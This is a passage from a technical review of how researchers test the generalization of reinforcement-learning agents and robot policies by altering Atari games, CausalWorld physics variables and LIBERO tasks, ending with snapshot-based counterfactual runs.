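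JAXtari also lets researchers package changes for others to reuse and combine. *Internal* changes take effect when the program constructs the game, before JAX compiles it. *Post-step* changes adjust the state after each step. In Kangaroo, for example, the internal version of a change to the monkeys replaces the function that controls them with one that does nothing. The post-step version lets the original function run, then sets the monkeys' status, positions and timers to zero. In causal terms, the internal version replaces the monkeys' equation once, while the post-step version overrides its result at every step. A post-step change cannot prevent anything that happens during the step.

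Internal changes can alter parts of a game that memory editing can't. In Kangaroo, they can center or mirror the ladders, or add a fourth to each level. They can also replace a coconut with a larger fireball, which changes both the picture and the size of the object that can hit the player.

| | Toybox | HackAtari | JAXtari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3 | over 33 | over 45 |
| Runs the original program | no | yes | no |
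| What the experimenter edits | named variables | bytes in memory | named variables and game functions |
| Main obstacle to adding a game | writing the game | decoding its memory | writing the game |

Delfosse and colleagues ran JAXtari on 15 games with a single A100 graphics processor, and it reached at least 1 million steps per second. The two fastest emulator-based systems, ALE-VectorEnv and EnvPool, reached at most 360,000 and 280,000 on a pair of server processors with 256 threads. For agents that learn from pixels, JAXtari was about five times as fast on average. When agents received a list of objects instead of a picture, simple games such as Pong ran at more than 100 million steps per second.

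The comparison involves different hardware, so it doesn't isolate the efficiency of the code. Part of the gain comes from JAXtari typically drawing only one frame in four, directly at the reduced size that the agent uses, while the emulator has to draw every frame. An agent can train for 100 million steps in an average of 32 minutes from pixels, or 8 minutes from lists of objects, while the usual setup with ALE takes many hours. An experimenter can therefore train many agents and test each one on many altered games, but the agents have to train in JAXtari's copies because policies don't transfer reliably between the copies and the originals.

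JAXtari has more ready-made changes for some games than for others. It includes the frozen opponent in Pong, and it can remove each shield in Space Invaders separately, which is most of what the Toybox experiment needs. For Breakout it offers a drifting ball, gravity and paddles of different sizes, but no set of launch angles or unfinished tunnels. Amidar has no ready-made changes yet, so anyone repeating the experiment with the four enemy rules has to write those rules first.

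## What failure in an altered game shows

An agent that plays Amidar well and then fails after a small change to the board may have memorized its way through the original game. The change may also have made the game harder, or made the picture so unfamiliar that the network's output was useless. In 2018, Witty and colleagues set out to measure how far a trained agent's skill extends. They began by sorting a game's states by how the agent could have come across them.

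### What the agent could have seen before

*On-policy* states are those the trained agent encounters, with more than some small probability, when it plays from the normal start. *Off-policy* states are those this agent doesn't encounter but another player could reach from the same start. *Unreachable* states are valid, but no player can reach them. An example is an Amidar board with one line segment filled before the player has moved. A screen of random pixels belongs to none of these groups because it isn't a state of the game.

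Witty and colleagues call good performance *repetition* in on-policy states, *interpolation* in off-policy states and *extrapolation* in unreachable ones. In each case the agent has to meet two conditions at every state s:

```
|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ     its estimate is close to what it goes on to collect
v*(s) − v_π(s) < β       what it collects is close to the best possible
```

Here v̂(s) is the agent's estimate of future reward from s, v_π(s) is the reward its policy earns from s, and v*(s) is the reward a perfect player would earn from s. The tolerances δ and β are small. For interpolation and extrapolation, the conditions must also hold for every possible first action, including those the agent would not choose.

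Much published work tests only repetition. Interpolation is a harder test, but a lookup table could pass it. Suppose an agent stores a separate value for every state of a small gridworld and explores until it has visited every state it can reach. Its estimates will be right everywhere it can go, but it can't apply what it learned in one state to another. This limitation shows only when the agent is tested in a state it can't reach. Unreachable states also help an outside evaluator who has no record of the agent's training and so can't tell which off-policy states it visited while exploring.

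Nobody knows the perfect score from every position in Amidar, so Witty and colleagues measured two other quantities. *Value estimate error* is v̂(s) − v_π(s), which is positive when the agent predicts more reward than it gets. *Total accumulated reward* is the reward the agent collects from s until the episode ends. A low total may mean that the agent plays badly or that its position is hopeless. The error depends less on the position, since a good agent should predict little reward from a hopeless one. But the error alone doesn't measure skill, because an agent that predicts no reward and earns none has an error of zero.

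### Five changes to Amidar

Witty and colleagues ran their tests in Intervenidar, their own version of Amidar. The player earns a reward the first time it crosses each line segment, and the episode ends when one of the five enemies touches the player. Before or during a game, the experimenter can move the player and the enemies, change how the enemies move, and choose which of the board's 88 segments are already filled.

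The main agent was a deep Q-network, an improved version of the one Mnih and colleagues had used. It trained for about 50 million actions, always from the same start and in a fully deterministic game. The experimenters then made one of five changes before play began:

- They removed between one and four enemies.
- They moved one enemy between 1 and 20 steps along its path.
- They added a vertical line segment in a random place.
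- They filled between one and four segments that did not touch each other.
- They started the player on a random free tile, at least one tile away from any enemy.

They also produced off-policy states, which need no special simulator. The agent either took over partway through a game from a person or a differently trained agent, or continued its own game after 10 or 20 random moves.

Filling segments and moving the player hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and it often died without crossing any segments. In one example, filling one segment cut the reward to about a tenth, although it brought the player closer to finishing the level.

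In ordinary play, the errors in the agent's estimates were small and split about evenly between overestimates and underestimates. In off-policy and unreachable states, it always overestimated. The errors were larger and the episodes shorter in unreachable states than in off-policy ones. The agent also earned least where it overestimated most, so it was both choosing bad moves and failing to detect that its situation had worsened.

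Witty and colleagues also compared the activity of the network's last layer in altered states with its activity in training states. The two differed most in the states where the agent did worst, so the network was not representing those boards as similar to training boards.

### Random opening moves

More training made the agent slightly worse on altered boards, even as its score in the ordinary game rose. Halving the size of the network's fully connected layers, which turn the processed picture into estimates, helped somewhat. Starting each training episode with 50 random moves helped most. It nearly doubled the agent's reward on all five altered boards and in games it took over from human players. With a shifted enemy, the agent then scored close to one that had trained on shifted enemies.

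Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, offer a likely explanation for why such detours help. Their simplest example is a cross-shaped world with a goal in the center and four training levels, each with its own background color and starting arm. If the agent sees only the shortest route in each level, color perfectly predicts the correct move, much as the floor predicted the pill's side in the sand-and-grass maze. An agent that relies on color then has no basis for choosing a move when the background is white. If it also explores the other arms of each level, it sees every color paired with every move, so color no longer predicts the correct one. The extra states help in this way even though they are no more similar to the test level than the original ones.

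Extra exploration can have a drawback, though. In a world of four connected rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to the experience from which a Q-network learned. Its success in new levels rose slightly, but its estimates of future reward became less accurate. Their own method confines the extra exploration to the start of each episode, much like the 50 random moves in Amidar, and then lets the agent learn normally from wherever it ends up. Agents trained this way did better in new levels and made more accurate estimates. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't fully isolate the trade-off between wider experience and accurate estimates.

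A higher score on altered boards doesn't necessarily mean the network has formed better general concepts of the game. Witty and colleagues froze the layers that process the picture and retrained the rest for 25 million steps with enemies that followed a different rule. The agents that had explored more showed no consistent advantage.

### Was the altered game harder?

Witty and colleagues also trained a separate agent on each kind of change, as a benchmark for how much reward the same training method could earn on the altered boards. With an added segment, the benchmark agent earned 94 percent of what the main agent earned in the ordinary game. The figure was 90 percent with a random start, 77 percent with filled segments, 74 percent with a shifted enemy and 14 percent with enemies removed.

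The four high figures show that a network of the same kind can earn most of the usual reward on the altered boards, which is evidence that the boards are not simply too hard.

Something must have gone wrong in training to produce the 14 percent, because removing enemies does not make Amidar far harder. The game is deterministic and the enemies follow a timetable, so replaying the main agent's ordinary moves would get past the remaining enemies just as before and earn the usual score, apart from any points for catching enemies. The variety of boards alone does not explain the failure. There are only 30 ways to remove between one and four of the five enemies, whereas there are 100 ways to shift one of them by up to 20 steps, and the agent trained on shifts did well.

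A benchmark is therefore only a lower limit on the score possible on a board. If it is high, the board can't explain the ordinary agent's failure, but a low benchmark doesn't rule out higher scores. When enemies are removed, the benchmark can't establish that the ordinary agent generalized badly, because an agent trained for that change may have done no better.

If some segments are filled in advance, a blind replay of the agent's recorded game would lose only the rewards for those segments, because the player can walk along a filled segment as easily as an empty one. The trained agent does worse than this replay, so it can't just be repeating a memorized sequence of moves. Its moves depend on the picture, including parts that should hardly matter to the next move.

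### From a low score to a shortcut

Researchers often conclude from a failure of this kind that the agent learned a shortcut. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent scores well in the original game.
2. The change leaves intact everything a competent player needs.
3. A competent player would therefore score about as well in the altered game.
4. The agent scores much worse.
5. The agent's original score therefore depended on something that the change disturbed.
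6. That something is a cue unrelated to the real task, which is to say a shortcut.

An experiment measures the two scores. The rest depends on knowledge of the game and on an idea of what a competent player is.

Saying that an agent has learned to avoid enemies implies that it will avoid them in new places, so failure there counts against the claim even if the altered state can't occur in normal play. Such a failure doesn't make an agent useless if it will only ever play from the standard start. The objection that the test is unfair because the altered state can't occur in normal play is weaker when the changes reflect variation the agent is likely to meet in use, as Witty and colleagues recommend. Their agents also did worse in off-policy states, which do occur when someone else has been playing.

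The objection about difficulty is more serious when an experimenter changes the rules of movement, which Witty and colleagues don't count as a test of extrapolation. An agent given a different start can work its way back to familiar situations and use what it knows, but under different rules those situations may never recur, and the best policy may be different. Many of the changes in HackAtari alter the rules in this way, including the one that freezes the opponent in Pong.

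Even in a fair test, a large drop in performance doesn't show that an agent was pursuing a different goal, because it may only have lost a skill. The maze agent that followed the floor walked efficiently to the wrong end, which is good evidence of what it was following. An Amidar agent that stands still provides no such evidence, since its network may simply give poor output for unfamiliar pictures. For a Pong agent suspected of tracking the opponent's paddle, the comparable evidence would be where the agent moves when the opponent is frozen, since it could lose a point for many other reasons.

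### Making the game easier

In their 2025 paper, Delfosse and colleagues answer the objection about difficulty by making most games easier. They argue that if an agent does worse in an easier game, the cause must be how it plays. They define a simplification as a change after which human players do at least as well as before.

Some of the changes clearly make a game easier. In Freeway, the cars stop, so the chicken only has to walk across. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting blocks of ice, the blocks line up and stay still. Other changes are barely visible, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels. Failure is harder to interpret in River Raid. The player normally scores by shooting, but in the altered game can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles and must score by dodging. A player who kept trying to shoot would do badly without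 having relied on any false cue.

Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, each with one to four variations. The paper's text gives the total as 30 variations, but its main results figure and appendix list have 32. Most of the agents came from public collections. All had trained for 200 million frames, nearly 39 days of play at the console's normal speed, with ALE's usual random repeats of the previous action. Because of these repeats, the agents could not have earned their scores by replaying a fixed series of moves, as an agent in deterministic Amidar could.

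Each agent played 30 episodes of each game. The researchers expressed the scores relative to those of expert human players and averaged the middle half of the results. Every algorithm they tested did worse on the variations overall, including DQN, its successors C51 and i-DQN, and PPO. The scores of SCoBots, whose policies are decision trees that work on objects instead of pixels, dropped the least overall, by 20 percent.

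How robust an agent looks depends on how its results are summarized. IMPALA, which has a larger network than the other agents that learn from pixels, remained better than expert humans on average, even in the altered games. But it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with people. An agent that starts with several times the human score can lose half of it and still be ahead.

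The method of scoring can also create a drop by itself. Delfosse and colleagues subtract the score of a player that moves at random, separately for the original game and the altered one:

```
change = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|
```

S is the agent's score and R is the random player's, in the modified and original games. In Pong, no player can win by more than 21 points. If the random player loses by 21 in the original and by only 15 against a weaker opponent, while a perfect agent wins both games by 21, the formula gives (36 − 42) / 42, a drop of 14 percent for an agent that cannot improve. Similarly, IMPALA's raw score in Bowling rose in the altered game, but the random player's score rose too, and the formula gave a loss. Raw scores should therefore accompany this measure whenever a change also helps the random player.

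### The human comparison

To check that the changes were simplifications, Delfosse and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 games, with one variation of each. They chose variations on which most of the agents had done worse, so IMPALA's 10 large losses out of 15 can't be used to estimate how often agents fail on simplifications in general.

Each participant practiced one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The paper is inconsistent about the number of participants, giving both 128 and 134. According to its appendix, 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions, with eight or nine per game.

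People kept up their scores on many but not all of the variations. Where they did worse, the change isn't a simplification by the paper's definition, and an agent's failure on it may again be due to difficulty.

The design also favors the human players because they all played the original first. They had at least 25 minutes of practice before the variation, and continued learning could have hidden any harm from the change. A second group that played the variation first would have let the researchers separate the two effects. In some games, people scored little better than the random player even in the original. They had almost no skill to lose, so a steady score in those games is weak evidence of how well people adapt.

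Practice may also matter because the agents were specialists after weeks of uninterrupted play, while the people were beginners. Delfosse and colleagues purposely avoided professional players because such players may be good at any new video game. Their comparison therefore leaves open whether a person with hundreds of hours of practice at one fixed game would adapt as easily as a beginner.

These weaknesses matter less for changes that clearly make the task easier, such as stopping the cars. On their project page, Delfosse and colleagues list crossing a road without moving traffic among the simple tasks at which agents fail. The Pong result is strong because freezing the opponent disables a shortcut that the researchers had identified beforehand but does not change the ball's path, and the agents' scores still fell. This supports the final step of the argument much better than a drop after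 an arbitrary change would, although the agent's paddle movements would be better evidence than its score.

### The same game in different coordinates

Some failures on HackAtari have less to do with a false cue than with how the game is represented in the agent's input. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained two agents on 13 Atari games with the same network design, training method and rewards. Both agents received lists of objects, but one was given each object's position on the screen and the other its position relative to an anchor, usually the player's character.

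In the original games, screen positions led to 54 percent of the human reference score and relative positions to 110 percent. On the HackAtari variations, the agent with screen positions lost 30 percent of its score, compared with 4 percent for the other. (These losses use the lowest possible score as their zero point instead of a random player's, so they aren't comparable with the 20 percent for SCoBots.)

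Derstroff and colleagues explain the difference with Asterix, a game in which the player collects objects that cross the screen on several levels. A cauldron five pixels to the player's right calls for the same response on every level. But a network that works with screen positions receives a different input on each level, so it has to learn the response again each time. If an experimenter then shifts the scene, the agent fails because it lacks experience with the new positions, even if it has always responded to the cauldron itself.

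The line between this and a shortcut isn't sharp, since a fixed screen position can also be a false cue. The remedy also requires human knowledge to choose the anchor. But the comparison shows that a large drop can almost disappear even when the agent learns from the same games and rewards.

### Changes that call for a different policy

In October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues used JAXtari to extend the tests to a wider range of changes. They trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games for 10 million steps each, then tested them on the ready-made modifications without further training. Most changes in performance were declines, and improvements were rare. In several games, simplifying the game or giving the same objects new images was enough to make an agent that learned from pixels fail.

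Delfosse and colleagues also report the average absolute change, and they take its distance from zero as a sign of consistent collapse. The signed changes are better evidence for that, because random variation alone would keep the average absolute change above zero even if agents gained as often as they lost.

They also warn that not every modification makes a meaningful test, because some change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. In their own collection, one modification of Asteroids penalizes shooting, so an agent that keeps shooting asteroids will lose points even though it learned exactly what the original game rewarded. One version of Breakout makes the game harder by shrinking the paddle to a width of 4. Another modification removes all the other cars from Enduro, a racing game. This leaves the player without its task, which is to overtake them, even though the change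 looks like a simplification.

The claim that a competent player would score about as well is false for such changes, so the rest of the argument fails too. Delfosse and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for changes to images, movement and rewards, and for simplifications and harder variants, but their summary results still combine the modifications.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, makes a related distinction between a new map, a new mode of play and a new game, each of which tests a different kind of generalization. It also describes SpireBench, a test based on the card game Slay the Spire, in which researchers consistently renamed every term in the game. The rules stayed the same, so the best policy did not change except for the names. The results showed that language models' performance depended partly on what they already knew about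 the game. Whether that knowledge counts as a shortcut depends on whether the researcher wants to measure reasoning from the rules or skill at Slay the Spire.

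## Setting physical variables in robot manipulation

Physical quantities have scales, so an experimenter who doubles the mass of a simulated block knows exactly how far the test departs from training. Changes to games, such as stopping the cars in Freeway or moving the shields in Space Invaders, have no common scale for comparing their size. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble et al., 2020) uses measurable physical changes in a family of robot tasks that all share the same variables.

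### Building shapes with three fingers

The simulated robot is TriFinger, which has three fingers with three joints each and moves blocks around a small arena. Its design is open source, and a laboratory can build a real one for about $5,000. In every task, the robot has to fill a goal shape with blocks and has ten seconds per block. Eight programs, called task generators, produce the goals:

- *Pushing*: move one block to a place on the floor.
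- *Picking*: lift one block to a given height.
- *Pick and Place*: move one block to the other side of a fixed barrier.
- *Stacking2*: stack two blocks.
- *Towers*: stack several blocks exactly on top of each other.
- *Stacked Blocks*: build a stable structure whose blocks need not line up.
- *Creative Stacked Blocks*: do the same when the goal shows only the bottom and top levels.
- *General*: reproduce the heap that formed when the simulator dropped some blocks.

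The experimenter can set gravity, the friction of the floor and the arena, and the mass, size, color, position and orientation of each block. They can also change the color and mass of the robot's parts, its joint angles and the goal shape. The agent receives either six pictures, three of the arena and three of the goal, or a list of numbers such as joint angles and the blocks' positions, speeds and sizes. Neither includes mass, friction or gravity, so these stay hidden from the agent.

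One score applies to all tasks:

```
score = (volume of the goal that blocks fill) / (total volume of the goal)
```

CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.task_generators.base_task* approximates the overlap using bounding boxes, each stored as two opposite corners, and counts a task as solved when the result is above 0.9. Two corners can't represent a rotation. If a cube is centered on a goal of the same size but rotated 45 degrees from it, the cube fills about 83 percent of the goal. The program still gives it a score of 1 if the goal's sides line up with the axes.

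The experimenter changes variables during training or testing with an *intervention actor*, a small program that receives the current values and returns new ones. The experimenter chooses which episodes it acts in, how often and at which step, so a block can become heavier while the robot is pushing it. CausalWorld's *Intervention Actors* page lists ready-made actors for goals, joints, block positions, colors and physical properties, and one that changes almost everything at random.

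### Two ranges for every variable

Ahmed and colleagues give each variable a range A, intended for training, and a range B, intended for tests outside the training conditions. The two ranges meet at one value and otherwise don't overlap. These are some of them, in kilograms and meters where units apply:

| Variable | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
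| Length of a block's side | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Strength of gravity | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
| Block's distance from the center | 0 to 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.15 |

Suppose an agent trains with every variable in range A. The experimenter can then draw the mass from B and everything else from A:

```
training:  mass from A,  size from A,  friction from A,  ...
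test:      mass from B,  size from A,  friction from A,  ...
```

If the score falls, the heavier blocks caused the drop. If the experimenter had drawn every variable from B, any of them could have caused it.

An average over range B mixes easy and hard cases. A block of 0.046 kilograms is barely heavier than the heaviest training block, while one of 0.1 kilograms weighs more than twice as much. The test also covers only blocks heavier than those used in training. Changing one variable in the program can also change several physical properties. If a block's side grows from 0.055 to 0.095 meters while its mass stays the same, its volume increases about fivefold and its density falls to about a fifth.

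Two problems in the documented code could mislead anyone who repeats these tests. The code's A and B ranges for block and floor colors are the reverse of those in the paper. More seriously, the command for a single random intervention draws from range A even when the experimenter has selected range B, so a researcher who relied on it would report range A results as range B results.

### What 180 agents learned in 2020

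The first study used four of the tasks: Pushing, Picking, Pick and Place, and Stacking2. Ahmed and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, under three training programs, or curricula:

- *Curriculum 0* changed nothing, so every episode began in the same way.
- *Curriculum 1* drew a new goal position and orientation from range A in every episode.
- *Curriculum 2* drew all variables from range A in every episode.

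Training each combination with five random seeds produced 180 agents. Those using PPO trained for up to 100 million steps, and the others for 10 million. None succeeded when the overlap score was the only reward, so the researchers added rewards for intermediate progress, such as bringing the fingers closer to the block and the block closer to the goal.

They then ran each agent for 200 episodes under each of these protocols, holding every variable not listed at its default value:

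| Protocol | What varied | Range |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | nothing | none |
| P1, P2 | block mass | A, B |
| P3 | block size | A |
| P4 | block's starting pose | A |
| P5 | goal pose | A |
| P6 | both poses | B |
| P7, P8 | both poses and block mass | A, B |
| P9 | both poses, block mass and floor friction | B |
| P10, P11 | everything | A, B |

The published results for Stacking2 cover only 11 of the 12 protocols, omitting the one for block size. P2 is the only protocol that draws exactly one variable from range B. Comparing P8 with P9 also isolates one variable, floor friction, but only when the other three are drawn from B. Block mass never varied in training for curricula 0 and 1, so conditions in range A are not necessarily familiar to those agents.

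On the pushing task, agents from curriculum 0 did well in the default setting and when the block started in new positions within range A, but poorly with new goals. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the success with new starting positions to exploration, because the agents had pushed the block all over the arena while learning. The agents couldn't have explored new goals this way, because the robot cannot move the goal. Witty and colleagues would call the new block positions off-policy states and the new goals unreachable states. Agents from curriculum 1, which had trained with different goals, handled new goals well and otherwise did about as well as those from curriculum 0.

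Agents trained with curriculum 2 learned no useful skill, although it might be expected to produce the most adaptable agents. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the agents may have needed more training, or that no single strategy may work for all the values, because the agents can't see some of them. For example, a light block on a slippery floor and a heavy block on a rough one require different forces. The agents' networks also had no memory, so they could hardly use a block's response to one push to plan the next. The study doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but an experimenter could do so by adding the hidden values to the observation and training again. If the agents then succeeded, that would support the second explanation.

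No agent stacked two blocks under any curriculum. The agents' scores stayed below 0.5, the score a robot gets for pushing the lower block into place and leaving the upper half of the goal empty. These results show what standard algorithms could do in 2020, but they are little evidence of what robots can learn now.

### Is every edit an intervention?

Ahmed and colleagues write that changes to the exposed variables can count as do-interventions. Changing a block's mass is a straightforward case, because the block stays where it is and the physics engine computes its later motion from the new mass. The conference version, *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2021), also explains that an agent should act the same way after a change of color, but should adjust its actions to a new mass and still succeed.

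Positions are harder to set, because an experimenter can ask for two blocks in the same place. In that case the program makes the edit, runs the physics for one step and checks whether the arena and the robot are in a possible state. If they aren't, it restores the earlier state and reports a failure. An experimenter who overlooks the report will count an unaltered run as an altered one.

Discarding the failed edits can introduce a correlation between variables. Suppose an experimenter draws block sizes and positions independently and keeps only the possible combinations. Large blocks collide with their neighbors more often, so the large blocks that remain tend to lie farther from other objects. Size is then correlated with position, much like the floor and the pill in the maze of Déletang and colleagues, and an agent that seems to fail because blocks are large may be failing because they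 are far from other objects. The experimenter can avoid this by restricting the ranges of size and position until every combination is possible.

The program skips the check when an edit involves a variable that belongs to the task generator, such as the dimensions of a tower. This is labelled "a hack for now" in a code comment. Such an edit could therefore leave blocks overlapping. Physics engines usually push overlapping blocks apart, so the blocks would soon move from the positions the experimenter chose.

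Other edits change more than the experimenter asked for. In CausalWorld's picking task, changing the block's size also changes the goal's size, and vice versa (*Source code for causal_world.task_generators.picking*). This keeps the task solvable, but the experimenter can't tell from the score whether the agent had trouble with a larger block or a larger goal, so it is more accurate to treat the two sizes as one variable.

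Without that link, the goal could become unattainable. A cube with sides of 0.055 meters can fill at most 19 percent of a cubic goal with sides of 0.095 meters. The general task code does not check whether a goal is attainable. Setting such a goal is a valid do-intervention, but the resulting low score is no evidence about the agent's skill, because even a perfect agent would score low.

### From simulated images to a real finger

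The agents in the 2020 study received a list of exact block positions, but outside a simulator most robots would have to find the block with a camera. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, adapted CausalWorld to study control from images with a single finger and one cube. They first trained an encoder, a network that compresses each picture into ten numbers. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy that received those numbers and the finger's joint angles and speeds.

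Training the encoder and the policy in two stages makes it possible to find where a failure begins. The encoder learned from pictures of cubes in eight colors, but the policy trained with only four of them, so the other four were new only to the policy. Other tests used colors that were new to both, and some replaced the cube with a sphere. Across 240 encoders and 11,520 policies, a policy's reward in training was related to its reward with colors from the encoder's training data, but not to its reward with colors outside that data.

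The agents handled the sphere better than one might expect for a shape that was new to the encoder. In the reaching task, where the finger has to touch the object, every policy came within 5 centimeters of the sphere on average when the sphere had a color from training. When its color was new too, almost 70 percent of the policies still came that close.

In the reaching task, Träuble and colleagues found only a weak relation between how well policies generalized and how *disentangled* their encoders were, meaning how closely each number tracked one property such as color or horizontal position. Researchers had hoped disentanglement would help, but the relation disappeared when the comparison was limited to encoders that preserved equally accurate information about the scene. A simpler and more useful test was to train a small network to recover the true positions and angles from the encoder's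 ten numbers, then measure its errors on altered pictures. Encoders with small errors tended to produce policies that handled similar alterations well. This test takes much less computation than training a policy, but it requires the true values behind each picture, which a simulator can supply.

The researchers also ran policies on the real robot without further training. They chose 50 policies whose encoders had done well on labeled real pictures and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80 percent brought the finger within 5 centimeters of the cube. Because of that selection, the figure doesn't measure how often an arbitrary policy would transfer. Reaching is also much easier than building, and for pushing on the real robot the paper gives successful examples but no success rate.

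### One change at a time for robots that follow instructions

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which receive camera pictures and a written instruction and produce movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, where the best models succeed more than 95 percent of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven factors of these tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models. These are the success rates, in percent, for four of them:

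| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Sensor noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
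| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Averaged over all ten models, performance fell by 62 percentage points with a new viewpoint, 60 with a new starting pose, and 23 with new background textures. A new viewpoint changes the picture but leaves the arm and the objects where they were, so the movements that worked before would still work. Unless the new view hides something important, a failure comes from misinterpreting the picture. A new starting pose requires different movements, so a failure there may come from either perception or movement.

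The viewpoint change affects only the outside camera, and the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a camera on the robot's wrist succeeded more than three times as often as the version without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of runs. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

The layout tests both added distracting objects and moved the target object, so Fei and colleagues tested each change separately. Adding distracting objects did little harm to several models, while moving the target did a lot. They conclude that the models had memorized where the target usually is. This is plausible, but success rates alone can't show whether a model reaches for the target's old position or moves aimlessly.

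Rewording the instruction reduced the models' performance relatively little, which could mean that they understood it well or that they ignored it, so Fei and colleagues ran two more tests. They first deleted the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and only the group of long tasks showed a large drop. Next, they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the model tended to go for the original object. The maze agent that walked to the wrong end provided the same kind of evidence. If each scene came with only one task in training, the model could have learned to identify the task from the scene without using the instruction.

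Scores on these tests have risen since. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), the model MCF-Proto reached 69.7 percent with new viewpoints, 66.0 percent with new starting poses and 98.3 percent with new lighting. It expresses movements relative to a local frame that it derives from the picture, instead of in fixed coordinates. Similarly, the Atari agents of Derstroff and colleagues did better with positions relative to the player. MCF-Proto's result also shows that at least 66 percent of the tasks with new starting poses are solvable. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 37.2 percent of them, so impossible tasks can't explain all of its failures there.

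*RoboSeed* (October 2026) reported that the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75 percent of the standard LIBERO runs and 80.03 percent of the altered ones, without extra training on the alterations. The second figure comes from one attempt at each of 10,030 altered tasks, which is enough for a precise overall rate but can't show whether the model would solve a particular task again. The overall rate also depends on how many tasks have each kind of alteration. *DIVA* (2026) counts 1,599 tasks with new viewpoints and 1,142 with new lighting, so progress on viewpoints raises the overall rate more than equal progress on lighting.

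Because the altered scenes are fixed, researchers can compare two models on identical tasks. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used 1,506 tasks to test whether a new design, JAM, improved on two existing systems, one built on the model Ovis-U1 and the other on Wan. JAM's main advantage was different against each baseline, which a single average would have hidden. Against the Ovis-U1 baseline, it was with new viewpoints, where JAM alone solved 71 tasks and the baseline alone solved 9. Against the Wan baseline, those counts were 31 and 28, and JAM's main advantage was with new starting poses, where the counts were 45 and 10.

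Tests of one factor at a time can't show what happens when several things change together, as they would in a kitchen or a warehouse. Fei and colleagues propose a measure for pairs of changes. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. Their measure then simplifies to:

```
gap = (s₁₁·s₀₀ − s₁₀·s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²
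```

The gap is zero when each change reduces success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. In that case, OpenVLA-OFT would succeed about 50 percent of the time (59.7 × 81.5 / 97.1) with both a new viewpoint and a reworded instruction. A lower rate would mean that each change makes the other harder to handle.

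## Running alternative futures from one saved moment

A success rate on altered robot scenes averages over many separate runs, each with its own history. If experimenters can save a run, they can instead compare two futures that share the same history. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of everything needed to resume a run from one moment. To *restore* a snapshot is to load it back into the simulator. A *branch* is a continuation from the restored snapshot, usually after one change.

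Suppose a Pong agent has just lost a point, and the experimenter wants to know whether the opponent's moving paddle misled it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save a snapshot at the moment the opponent hits the ball.
2. Load it into two copies of the simulator, each with its own copy of the agent.
3. Freeze the opponent's paddle in one copy and leave the other alone.
4. Supply both copies with the same random inputs.
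5. Run both until the point ends, then compare the agent's moves and the result.

The unchanged copy also tests the method. It should repeat the original run exactly, and if it doesn't, the snapshot lacks something.

### What a snapshot has to contain

Déletang and colleagues describe the agent with a pair of equations that match the two for its environment. The agent's memory m changes with each observation o, and its action a depends on the memory. The random seed ω can affect both:

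```
m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, ω)
a_t = A(m_t, ω)
```

Continuing a run therefore requires a world state, the agent's memory, its last action and a source of random numbers. Each of these has parts that are easy to overlook.

The world state includes timers. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) presents Interphyre, a simulator of two-dimensional physics puzzles. Many of its puzzles count as solved only after two objects have touched for a certain time. If a snapshot kept the objects' positions but not how long they had been touching, the restored run could succeed too late or too early.

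The agent's memory can be as simple as the last four frames of an Atari game. If the experimenter restores the game but not those frames, the agent still sees frames from the previous branch, which show events that haven't happened in the new one.

Random numbers may come from more than one place. Farama's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, a wrapper around the Atari emulator, seeds one generator for randomly skipping frames and another inside the emulator. A snapshot needs the current state of both. Because the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action at random, it needs that action too. (In cryptography, copying a generator's state is a hazard, since two programs could then produce the same secret numbers. Mbed TLS's *Random generator state cloning* treats it as a problem to solve. For a paired experiment, it is exactly what the experimenter wants.)

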